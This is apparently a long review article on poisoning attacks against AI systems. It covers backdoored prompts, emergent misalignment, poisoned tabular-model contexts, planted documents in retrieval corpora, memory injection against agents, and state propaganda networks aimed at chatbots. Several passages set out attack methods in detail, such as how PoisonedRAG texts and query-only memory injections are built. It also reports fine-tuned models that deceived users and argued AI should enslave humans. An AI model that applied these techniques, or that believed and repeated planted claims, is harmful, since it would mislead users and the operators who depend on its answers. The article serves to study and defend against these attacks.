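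On film reviews, the backdoor worked 48 percent of the time in the smallest model, 99 percent in the middle one and 100 percent in the largest. Results on other tasks were less regular. In the largest model, for example, the backdoor worked only 59 percent of the time when sorting news articles by topic. Users could not avoid the backdoor by looking for a better prompt, because the prompts that gave the highest accuracy also tended to make the backdoor more reliable.

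The attack succeeded less often when the context included a few reviews that contained the trigger and had correct labels. These examples were evidence that the trigger had no bearing on the label, so the context and the weights can hold conflicting associations for the same trigger. In practice, a user would have to know the trigger to use this as a defense. A user with access to the weights could remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger, by fine-tuning the model on ordinary text for about 500 steps.

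The correcting examples had less effect in larger models, which Kandpal and colleagues took as a sign that larger models rely more on their training and less on the prompt. Yet Xiang and colleagues found that the models that reasoned best were the most vulnerable to a corrupted prompt. The two results may be compatible, because Kandpal's demonstrations had to overcome a habit deliberately created through fine-tuning, whereas Xiang's led the model to extend a pattern it had not been specifically trained against.

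### From narrow examples to broad misbehaviour

The effects of training on bad examples can extend well beyond what the examples show. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. When prompted on subjects unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans.

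In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025), Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues tested whether examples in the context could do the same without fine-tuning. They filled the context with bad examples from one narrow area, then asked harmless questions about something else. According to the paper's original abstract, three leading models gave broadly misaligned answers between 2 and 17 percent of the time after 64 examples, and up to 58 percent after 256. The later version reports the effect in the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen model families.

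As with fine-tuning, the models misbehaved in ways that the examples did not contain. They seem to have drawn a general conclusion about how to behave, and more examples made that conclusion stronger. But the context also competes with the model's safety training, which suggests a simpler defence than retraining. Misbehaviour became less common when Afonin and colleagues instructed the models to prioritise safety, and more common when they told the models to prioritise the context. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and having a model reason before it answered did not reliably help.

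Examples in the context do not always reproduce the effects of fine-tuning. In a related effect, a model fine-tuned on harmless facts about a historical figure starts to answer unrelated questions as that person would. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that examples in the context could cause this kind of generalisation too, but not with three of the datasets from the original fine-tuning work, which were about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds.

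### The same table, as context or as training data

Tabular foundation models are a simpler test of whether a prompt is training data than language models, whose prompts can contain almost anything. Developers pretrain a tabular model on many tables, and a user then gives it a new table with some labeled rows and some unlabeled ones. The model predicts the missing labels in one pass, without adjusting its weights. Anyone using an older program would call the labeled rows a training set.

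Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on network intrusion detection. The models had to classify rows of network traffic data as benign or malicious. They received 2,000 labeled rows as context and were tested on 1,000 others. The group repeated every test five times with different rows.

For the backdoor attack, Nassiri and colleagues set a few measurements in some of the labeled rows to an extreme value and labeled those rows benign. They then made the same change to malicious traffic and counted how often the models accepted it as benign. On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, ten poisoned rows out of 2,000 gave an attack success rate of 95.9 percent with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7 percent with TabICL. On N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from hijacked household devices, the rates were 100 and 99.7 percent. Even with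 a fifth of the CIC-IDS2017 rows poisoned, both models still classified more than 99.8 percent of ordinary traffic correctly.

The extreme value was ten standard deviations above the average, so a simple check for implausible measurements would probably have caught it. Mislabeling rows without a trigger did much less damage. With 5 percent of the rows mislabeled, both models remained more than 99 percent accurate on CIC-IDS2017. At 20 percent, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9 percent accurate, while TabICL fell to 88.2 percent.

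Nassiri and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only choose which genuine, correctly labeled rows go into the context. This attacker picked benign traffic that closely resembled malicious traffic, and the reverse. Filling up to 20 percent of the context with these rows had no measurable effect, even on the test rows that were hardest to classify. Other ways of choosing rows might work better, such as leaving out one type of attack altogether. Both datasets were also so easy that the models had few close decisions to get wrong.

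For comparison, the group included XGBoost, a widely used program that builds decision trees from training data. They trained it on the clean version of the rows, so the attack success rate was 0 percent at every level of poisoning. This result doesn't show that XGBoost is more robust, but it does confirm that the attack works through the labeled rows. Nassiri and colleagues cite earlier work in which Pleiter and colleagues planted strong backdoors in XGBoost by poisoning its training data. When they altered the test rows instead, a conventional evasion attack, XGBoost also made many errors.

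An outsider who slips ten rows into a company's table may not know which program the company uses. If the company uses XGBoost, everyone would agree that the outsider has poisoned the training data. With TabPFN-2.5, the weights stay the same and the attack happens at inference time. The attacker does the same thing in both cases, and the company suffers the same kind of harm.

### Test-time poisoning

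Researchers have not agreed on a name for such attacks. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, divide attacks on reasoning models into "train-time poisoning" and "test-time poisoning", and put *BadChain* in the second group. Nassiri and colleagues call them "context-time" attacks and reserve "test-time" for changes to the row the model has to classify. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists corrupted demonstrations as a form of data poisoning, but notes that they act at inference and do not change the weights. "Test-time poisoning" is also ambiguous, because Cong, He and colleagues used it for attacks on models that update their weights after deployment.

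There is a good case for classifying every attack through the context as an inference-time attack. The weights are unchanged, so anyone who uses the same model with a clean context gets clean answers. The developer can neither cause nor prevent the attack by choosing different training data. An attacker with access to the system can see the result immediately and try again, as an evader can. Recovery is far easier than after ordinary poisoning, because the company with the five emails can delete the bad one and its next request will be unaffected.

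Chaudhari and colleagues argue that test-time poisoning takes more effort, because the attacker must intercept a user's input, control the system prompt or insert demonstrations while the model is in use. In their attack, the attacker poisons a public fine-tuning dataset and then waits for others to download it. Their account of test-time poisoning describes *BadChain* accurately but fits the other experiments less well. An attacker who alters a pool of examples, as in the work of He and colleagues, can also finish before the victim queries the model.

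Unchanged weights are weaker evidence than they seem that a prompt isn't training data. The nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier has no weights. It stores its examples and compares each new input with them, so nearly all the calculation happens at test time. Its examples are still training data by any normal use of the term, and an attacker who adds false ones is poisoning that data.

The Berkeley games lead to a similar conclusion. In the causative game, the defender's procedure H turns training data X into a classifier, f = H(X). Let X be the company's five emails, and let H consist of placing them before each new message and running the language model. The result is a classifier for any email, and changing one of the five can change how it labels new messages. An attacker who makes such a change alters the classifier's training data, though not the language model's. An attacker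 who only rewrites the new message is playing the exploratory game. This argument holds whether or not the model performs gradient descent internally.

It does depend on being able to tell the examples from the input. In a table of labeled rows or a prompt with five labeled emails, that is easy. In an ordinary conversation, an earlier message can be a question, an example and an instruction at once, and the same person may have written everything. A user who fills the context with bad examples to make a model misbehave, as in the experiments of Afonin and colleagues, has corrupted only that user's own conversation. This is closer to evasion, because the user is looking for an input that the finished model handles badly. It becomes more like poisoning if someone else wrote the examples and the user's question is innocent. (Documents that reach the context through search or memory are harder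 to place, since nobody chose them as examples.)

The effect of a poisoned prompt ends with the context, but the attack can continue for as long as the prompt is reused. If the company puts the same five emails in front of every message it receives, a wrong label among them affects all its mail until somebody notices. That could take years, and the developer might replace the language model several times in the meantime.

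"Poisoning" is the more useful word for deciding what to protect. Nassiri and colleagues recommend checking where the context comes from and whether its labels are correct, as one would for a training set. For investigating and repairing the damage, "inference-time" is more useful because, as *When Thoughts Become Memory* points out, deleting part of the context and rerunning the model shows how much that part mattered. The Berkeley group's RONI defence did something similar for spam filters, but it needed extra training for each message. For the company with five emails, the same check takes five extra runs of the model.

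The check is less effective against a backdoor. If a model learns a trigger from ten rows, deleting one leaves nine, and the answer may not change. The defender also needs a test input that contains the trigger, or the model will behave normally whichever rows are present.

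## Is planting a document for an AI to retrieve a training-time attack?

The company with the five labeled emails chose them itself. Many companies leave that choice to retrieval software, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Someone who adds a document to the collection the software searches doesn't change the model's weights but may change the answers other people get.

### How a planted document reaches the answer

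Before anyone asks a question, a neural network called an encoder turns each document into a list of numbers, its embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The program stores the embeddings in an index, and when a question arrives it does the following:

1. It uses an encoder to turn the question into an embedding too.
2. It scores every document by how well its embedding matches the question's, often by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.
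3. It picks the k documents with the highest scores.
4. It places their text in the context along with the question, and the language model writes an answer.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, k is 2, and a customer asks a shop's assistant how long refunds take. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). The refund policy, at (0.9, 0.4), scores 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96. A help page that mentions refunds, at (0.5, 0.8), scores 0.88, and a page about parking, at (0.1, 0.3), scores 0.26. The model therefore receives the policy and the help page. If an attacker adds a page at (0.8, 0.7), it scores 1.06 and ranks first, and the help page is no longer retrieved. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studies this effect separately, because a planted page can displace genuine evidence before the language model receives any text.

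In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out two conditions for a planted text to work. The system must retrieve it for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. They wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition. The first part is a copy of the question, because the system retrieves text that resembles the question. The second is a false statement of about 30 words, which GPT-4 wrote and revised until a model that read only this statement gave the attacker's answer. This usually took one to three attempts. For example, to make a system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, the text asks who the CEO of OpenAI is and then reports that Cook has left Apple to take the job.

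The attack works best when the planted texts contain both the question and the false statement. In one test, it succeeded 97 percent of the time with both parts. When the texts contained only the false statement, the program retrieved about half of them, and the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time. When they contained only the question, the program retrieved all of them but gave the attacker's answer 3 percent of the time.

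### The nearest-neighbour test

Retrieval works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights but whose stored examples are still training data. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats adding false examples to such a classifier as ordinary data poisoning, and cites the Berkeley paper of 2006 among its sources for the term.

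They also worked out how much poison such a classifier can tolerate. If the leading label has a votes and the runner-up has b, and the runner-up wins ties, the result can't change as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

⌈(a − b)/2⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine neighbours split seven to two, that is two. Each poisoned example can at worst replace a neighbour that voted for the leader, so two of them narrow the vote to five against four, and a third reverses it. The size of the training set doesn't appear in the formula. In the one-threshold filter, the poisoner needed more messages as the clean data grew, but here the attacker only has to win among the nine nearest examples.

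A retrieval index resembles this classifier in most respects. The operator stores texts, the program finds the nearest ones, and the result depends on what they contain. As with the five emails, the attacker changes the stored texts before the victim asks anything, so the attack is causative if those texts count as training data.

The retrieved documents differ from training examples in two ways. They aren't labeled, and the model doesn't count them as votes, since it can ignore a document or rely on what it learned in training. The first difference is mostly one of format. If the company put its labeled emails in an index and retrieved the five most similar to each new message, those emails would serve as training examples as before. The second difference affects how often the attack works, but not what the attacker controls.

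A planted document has a local effect: one about refunds does not affect the system's answers about parking. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that they had not targeted, the system retrieved planted texts for 0.3 percent of them, and none of the answers changed. Although training is supposed to generalise, this local effect does not by itself rule out calling the attack a training-time attack, because a stored example in a nearest-neighbour classifier also affects only inputs close to it.

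### A few texts among millions

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tried to create passages that a search program would retrieve for almost any question. They started with an ordinary passage and replaced one token at a time, choosing replacements that made its embedding more similar to those of a group of sample questions. The finished passages were 50 tokens of near-gibberish. They added these to a collection of 2.6 million passages and tested them on new questions. With the retrieval model Contriever, a single added passage appeared in the top 20 results for 84.2 percent of questions. With ten added, at least one appeared for 98.1 percent. The attack worked less well on other retrieval models, but with 500 added, each of the five main models tested retrieved at least one for at least half the questions.

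These passages depend heavily on the encoder used to write them. When Zhong and colleagues tried them on a different encoder, the success rate was below 0.5 percent, and it was zero against BM25, a standard keyword search. The passages also meet only the first of the two conditions. When Zou and colleagues tried to change a language model's answers with the same method, it worked about 1 to 3 percent of the time.

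Their own attack needed no access to the encoder. They chose 100 questions from each of three test sets. For each question, they picked a wrong answer and planted five texts. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the attack succeeded for 97 percent of the questions when the collection held 2.7 million texts, 99 percent when it held 5.2 million and 91 percent when it held 8.8 million. In a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were between 94 and 100 percent.

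The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the exact wording of each question. When another model rephrased the questions before the search, success in the smallest collection fell from 97 to 87 percent. The scoring was also generous, since it counted any response that contained the attacker's chosen answer as a success. One such response credited the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* to John Williams "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. A check by hand lowered GPT-4's success rate from 97 to 92 percent, so the scoring exaggerated the result only slightly.

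Assuming that the attacker can plant five texts for every question may be less realistic. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues that a real attacker might be able to edit one public paragraph or create one page, but could not count on controlling several coordinated documents. Real collections also differ from test sets. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a trial on 156,777 technical documents from a large network security company. Planted documents written to suit general security texts were never retrieved. The company's documents were full of product names, code and configuration commands, and were indexed with a different encoder from the one used to prepare the attack. When the attacker adjusted the planted documents using the company's own encoder, they ranked first or second in all three scenarios tested.

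Three scenarios are too few for a reliable success rate, and a high rank doesn't show that the document changed the model's answer. But the results fit those of Zhong and colleagues, whose passages also failed when the encoder was different. An outsider planting a document in a specialised collection probably has to know something about that collection, whereas including a copy of the user's question works fairly well in a general one.

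### When genuine sources compete

Genuine documents usually compete with the planted ones for places in the context. Zou and colleagues measured the effect of this competition by varying how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, with a simple majority vote for comparison. The last row assumes that all the genuine texts support the right answer.

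| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Planting more texts makes the attack more likely to succeed, but a single planted text alongside four genuine ones still succeeded about half the time. Retrieving more documents didn't stop the attack either. With 50 texts in the context, about five of them planted, it still worked for 41 percent of the HotpotQA questions.

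One reason may be that many of the genuine texts don't address the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined the five texts retrieved for each of 50 questions in an unpoisoned system. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. A planted text may therefore compete with only one or two texts that support the correct answer, and unlike an encyclopedia passage, it was written to answer that exact question.

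A genuine source that gives a clear answer can defeat the attack. When GPT-4 was asked who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?", it received a planted text that credited John Newton and a genuine passage that named William Chatterton Dix. It correctly answered Dix.

Zhang and colleagues designed a single planted text to overcome opposition from genuine sources. It repeats the question, names the correct answer but attributes it to many outdated sources, and claims that the latest data support the attacker's answer. The genuine sources' agreement then looks like evidence that they are old. The group reports higher success rates than those of four earlier attacks on three test sets. The attacker has to know the correct answer in advance, but can usually get it by asking the system.

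Attackers may also compete with each other. If two companies plant pages that recommend their own products, at least one won't get the result it wanted. According to recent benchmarks cited in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), success rates measured with one attacker are misleading for this reason. The competition doesn't necessarily help the user, who may get one company's advertisement instead of the other's.

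### Memory that outlasts the conversation

An assistant's memory is also a searchable collection, but the system adds to it during ordinary use. An attacker may be able to write to it directly, or may only need to get the system to record something false.

*AgentPoison* (2024) describes an attack on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The attacker plants malicious records in an agent's memory or document collection and searches for a trigger phrase that gives any question containing it an unusual embedding, close to those of the planted records. When a question contains the phrase, the agent retrieves those records and follows their example. The attack is a backdoor that requires no model training, and it worked on three kinds of agent. However, the attacker needs access to the memory and a way to get the trigger into a question.

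Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. They attacked agents that save each question with the reasoning used to answer it, and later retrieve similar records as examples. Suppose the attacker wants a hospital's agent to return patient B's prescription whenever somebody asks about patient A. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a note that A's data is now stored under B. The agent reasons accordingly and saves the record. The attacker then asks again with a slightly shorter note, and the agent retrieves the earlier record as an example and makes the same mistake. After several rounds the note is gone, and the newest record contains only an ordinary question about A and reasoning that leads to B.

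Across several agents and tasks, the attack got 98.2 percent of the intended records into memory, and 76.8 percent of later questions about the victim produced the false reasoning. Genuine records sometimes protected the agent. As the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of hospital data fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent, perhaps because questions about different patients were so alike that most of the records retrieved were genuine. On a shopping task, the rate barely changed.

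The memories in these experiments started with four records or none, so a system with years of genuine records might be harder to poison. Dong and colleagues also assumed that all users share one memory. If each user has a separate memory, an attacker has to get into the victim's account or persuade the victim to add the poisoned records.

Some companies already attempt the second method. Microsoft (2026) found web pages with "Summarize with AI" buttons whose links contained hidden instructions. When a user clicked, the link sent an AI assistant a request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than criminals, and one sold security products. Free software for making such buttons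 was already available.

This is good evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants' memories, but weaker evidence that they succeed. Microsoft counted the requests but not how many recommendations changed, and it reports that the requests' effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, behaviour that others had reported in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, no longer occurred.

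### Why a stored note behaves like poison

A malicious instruction in a single conversation normally disappears with the context. Memory changes this, as the notation of *MemoryDojo* (2026) shows. After session t, the system updates its memory:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here Mₜ₋₁ is the old memory, τₜ is the record of everything that happened in the session, and U is whatever procedure the system uses to write and merge notes. When the next session begins with a request xₜ₊₁, the system retrieves the notes

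cₜ₊₁ = ρ(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁)

and adds them to the context, where ρ is the search. If a web page that the assistant read in session t contained something malicious, the page is part of τₜ, and U may save it in Mₜ. The attacker can then leave. The user's next request may be entirely innocent, but the note is already waiting for it.

The first equation has the form of an online learner, which combines its current state with new data to produce its next state, as the moving sphere did with its centre. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the system as a whole changes in response to its inputs. The effects can also accumulate. If a false note influences session 5, the system may save a summary of that session that repeats the false information, and deleting the original note would not remove the summary.

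Stored notes don't necessarily lose their effect as new data arrives, either. Clean messages pulled the one-threshold filter back towards its old position, but a note about accounting software stays where it is in the index however many notes about holidays are added. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *InjecMEM* that a single interaction could steer an assistant's later answers on a chosen topic, and that the attack still worked as the memory changed. Answers on other topics were unaffected, so the user would have little reason to look for a problem.

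### Poisoning or prompt injection?

Vassilev and colleagues at NIST classify attacks like *PoisonedRAG* as inference-time attacks. In their taxonomy, an attacker who can change the documents a deployed model reads has "resource control", which is separate from control of the training data. They list "knowledge base poisoning" as a form of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places malicious content where the model will read it.

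Most research papers call these attacks poisoning, but several agree with NIST that they don't happen during training. Zhong and colleagues distinguish "corpus poisoning" from data poisoning because the retrieval model stays the same. Zou and colleagues say that they do not poison any model's training data, and Dong and colleagues note that memory records act only during inference. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) explains that retrieval makes the document collection part of the model's input.

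For language model developers, the inference-time label is right for the same reasons as with a poisoned prompt. The false text is similarly easy to remove once someone finds it. The operator can delete a document, and Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and remove any they don't recognise.

The name "prompt injection" can mislead, though, because it suggests that the planted text contains instructions. The texts in *PoisonedRAG* state something false without instructing the model. They succeeded 97 percent of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 62 percent when Zou and colleagues instead planted instructions to give the wrong answer. A filter that removes instructions from retrieved documents would miss the false statements.

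For someone who runs the whole system, "poisoning" describes the problem better. The victim asks a harmless question, the false text is already in the index, and everyone who asks something similar may get the same wrong answer. By the Berkeley definition, the attack is exploratory against the language model. It is causative against a system that includes the index if storing documents counts as training, as storing examples does for a nearest-neighbour classifier.

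The same page can still be used in either kind of attack. If a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page and hidden text on the page distorts the summary, the attacker has altered the input the system was meant to process, as a spammer does with a disguised advertisement. If the page is in an index and distorts the answer to a question about something else, it has become part of what the system uses to answer everybody. A "Summarize with AI" button can do both with one click, since the request is an input to the current session and the note it leaves in the assistant's memory affects later sessions. Microsoft therefore labels the request as prompt injection and the note as memory poisoning, using terms from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

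## When a chatbot repeats planted claims, did it learn them or look them up?

The operator of a company's document index can check which texts the language model received before it answered, but users of a public chatbot usually can't. If a propaganda site publishes a false story and the chatbot repeats it, the developer may have trained the model on the story, or the software may have found the page in a web search just before answering. The user sees the same answer either way, and the same page can influence the chatbot through both training and search.

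The usual names for such attacks don't distinguish claims a chatbot learned in training from claims it looked up. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) uses "AI grooming" and "data poisoning" interchangeably for planting false claims online to influence chatbots, including those connected to a search engine.

### Telling the routes apart

Suppose an investigator asks a chatbot about a planted claim many times. The planted page is among the search results in a share e of the attempts. The chatbot repeats the claim in a share a of its answers when the page is there, and in a share b when it isn't. Overall, the share of answers that repeat the claim is

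e × a + (1 − e) × b

If e is 0.6, a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, this comes to 34 percent. Deleting the page reduces e to zero, and the chatbot then repeats the claim in 10 percent of its answers. Anything the model learned about the claim in training contributes to b, but so can other pages with the same claim, or the model accepting the question's premise. Asked why a minister resigned, for example, a model may supply a reason even though nobody resigned. The investigator can estimate this last effect by asking similar questions about claims that nobody has published.

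With search turned off, a chatbot can't look up any pages. If it still repeats the planted claim but doesn't agree with claims invented for the test, it probably learned the planted claim in training. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a model may decline to discuss recent news without sources, whatever its training data contained.

Citations are easier to check. A link to the planted page is good evidence that the chatbot got the claim from search, but a missing link is only weak evidence that it didn't. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

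The date a claim first appeared can help show whether a chatbot learned it or looked it up. A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so a claim that first appeared after the cutoff can't be in the weights. An older claim could have come from training or search. Training and releasing a new model normally takes months, so a claim that appears in answers within days of its publication almost certainly came from search.

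### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suggested that the sites were probably meant for AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

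The best-known test of whether planting claims works comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report the results in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, which the AI Incident Database reprints in full. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the claim, 48.22 percent refuted it and the rest did neither.

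Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. Sadeghi and Blachez had mostly written about "retrieved data", although they also described training data as a target. The clearest evidence in their NewsGuard audit points to search. When asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, one chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its results on 6 March, so a developer would have had at most two weeks to train a model on that article and release it.

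The source of the other false answers is less clear. About 151 answers repeated a claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those refuted it. At least 95 false answers therefore had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, and the others may have found the claim elsewhere, learned it in training or repeated it from a leading question. NewsGuard did not report any tests with search turned off.

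Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 yes-or-no questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site, but only four used the link to support the claim.

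Much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent probably comes from differences in wording and scoring. Ukraine's President Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, Trump's social network, but NewsGuard asked chatbots why he had, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution. Its figure is a reasonable measure of how chatbots respond to leading questions, but it overstates how often somebody asking a neutral question would see misinformation.

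How often the chatbots linked to Pravda sites also depended on the subject of the question. Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers linked to a Pravda site. Five questions taken from NewsGuard produced 14 links in 160 answers. Five more, about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories, produced 20 links in 160 answers. The researchers attribute this to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns mostly poor sources.

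Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to grooming, which they define as getting falsehoods into training data. The pattern suggests search but doesn't rule out training, because a false claim that nobody contradicts may also be easier to plant in a model's weights, as the laboratory work on pretraining suggests. A data void also doesn't show why a page is there, since a propagandist could fill one on purpose. They thought this unlikely because the network republishes everything, including stories that Western media cover well.

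In the audit, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to a Pravda site. The audit doesn't show whether Gemini found those claims on other sites, learned them in training or made them up.

Some Pravda stories may reach chatbots through both training and search. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Pravda content in chatbots' answers and in Wikipedia's references, and developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. The evidence for search is strong when a chatbot cites a Pravda page or repeats a very recent story, but there is no comparable evidence that the network has changed any commercial model's weights.

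### The reports of 2026

NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news generally. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that the ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. According to Mezha, a Ukrainian news site, Sadeghi attributed the rise to live search, because the chatbots now looked up subjects they had previously declined to discuss. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28 percent for 11 chatbots and 10 claims.

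Three other reports from 2026 deal with Russian or other state-linked sources. The think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises the results in Ukrainian. GDI asked about false or contested claims that hardly any mainstream outlet had covered. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, examined answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

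| Report | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demos, in InternetUA | 3,000 answers from five models | About one in six supported the claims, 31% used them without naming their origin, 52% refuted them |
| GDI | 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

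These percentages measure different things. GDI deliberately tested data voids, so its 70 percent figure is weak evidence about ordinary questions, and it includes answers that repeated a claim while warning about it. Mistral presented the claim as true in about a third of its answers, and Claude in about a fifth. The NATO study counted citations in answers that were generally factual.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that Pravda sites accounted for only 1 percent of the hostile citations. Most led to openly Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented subjects. This contradicts the data-void explanation as an account of all Russian sources, but is consistent with the narrower finding that chatbots turn to Pravda sites for obscure claims. Citations of hostile sources did not increase before the election, so the researchers mainly blame how the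 assistants select sources rather than a coordinated campaign.

GDI's report has the best timing evidence. On 19 July 2026 Russian state media announced the capture of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia had not taken. Mistral confirmed the capture in August, too soon to have learned the claim in training. When asked the same question eight times, it gave answers ranging from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact, so an investigator who asks only once can easily be misled.

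GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. These sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34. In the notation above, e fell almost to zero for the blocked sites, but b remained. Other sites may have carried the same claims, but the test can't rule out that Claude had learned them or that the questions suggested them. The sample of 34 pairs is also too small to detect a modest effect.

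### A false report of the president's death

Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum, post false claims for AI systems to pick up. The forum started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). One post claimed that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vice President Vance bit him, and gave Vance's age at death as 205. Antipov (2026) reported in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* that fake screenshots and an imitation website made the story look better supported.

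By 25 June, users of the search engine DuckDuckGo were seeing an AI summary that said Trump was dead. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, lists the outside models that the company uses, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both came out in 2025, before the forum existed. Some of the others are newer, but 18 days was too short to train a model on the story and release it, so the summary must have relied on search results.

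The forum's members may also hope to corrupt future training data, and crawlers can still copy their posts. Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the forum because its content is clearly satire. For a model to learn the rabies story in training, the posts would have to outweigh an enormous number of accurate reports about the president.

### Thirteen words in a comment

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell study that the press covered in June 2026, examines how user comments can sway AI search. It focuses on deep-research agents, which answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. For a given topic, these searches often return the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as a Reddit thread, so an attacker can pick a page to target without knowing how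 users will word their questions.

Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants and antivirus software, to three openly available agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They considered it unethical to post false comments on real sites, so they intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the short extract from one frequently retrieved page. The added words recommended something invented, such as a restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca.

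| Agent | Altered page retrieved | Invented name in the report | Invented name, when the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

When an agent did not retrieve the altered page, its report never mentioned the invented name, so b was zero and the whole effect came through search. This is expected, because nobody had published these recommendations before and the models could not have learned them. The experiment separates learning from search better than any of the audits, but only for text that the researchers inserted.

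The attack became somewhat weaker when two of the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of short extracts. Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic. Those words made up 0.5 to 3.9 percent of the retrieved text. The reports still included the invented name in 30 to 53 percent of cases where an agent retrieved an altered thread.

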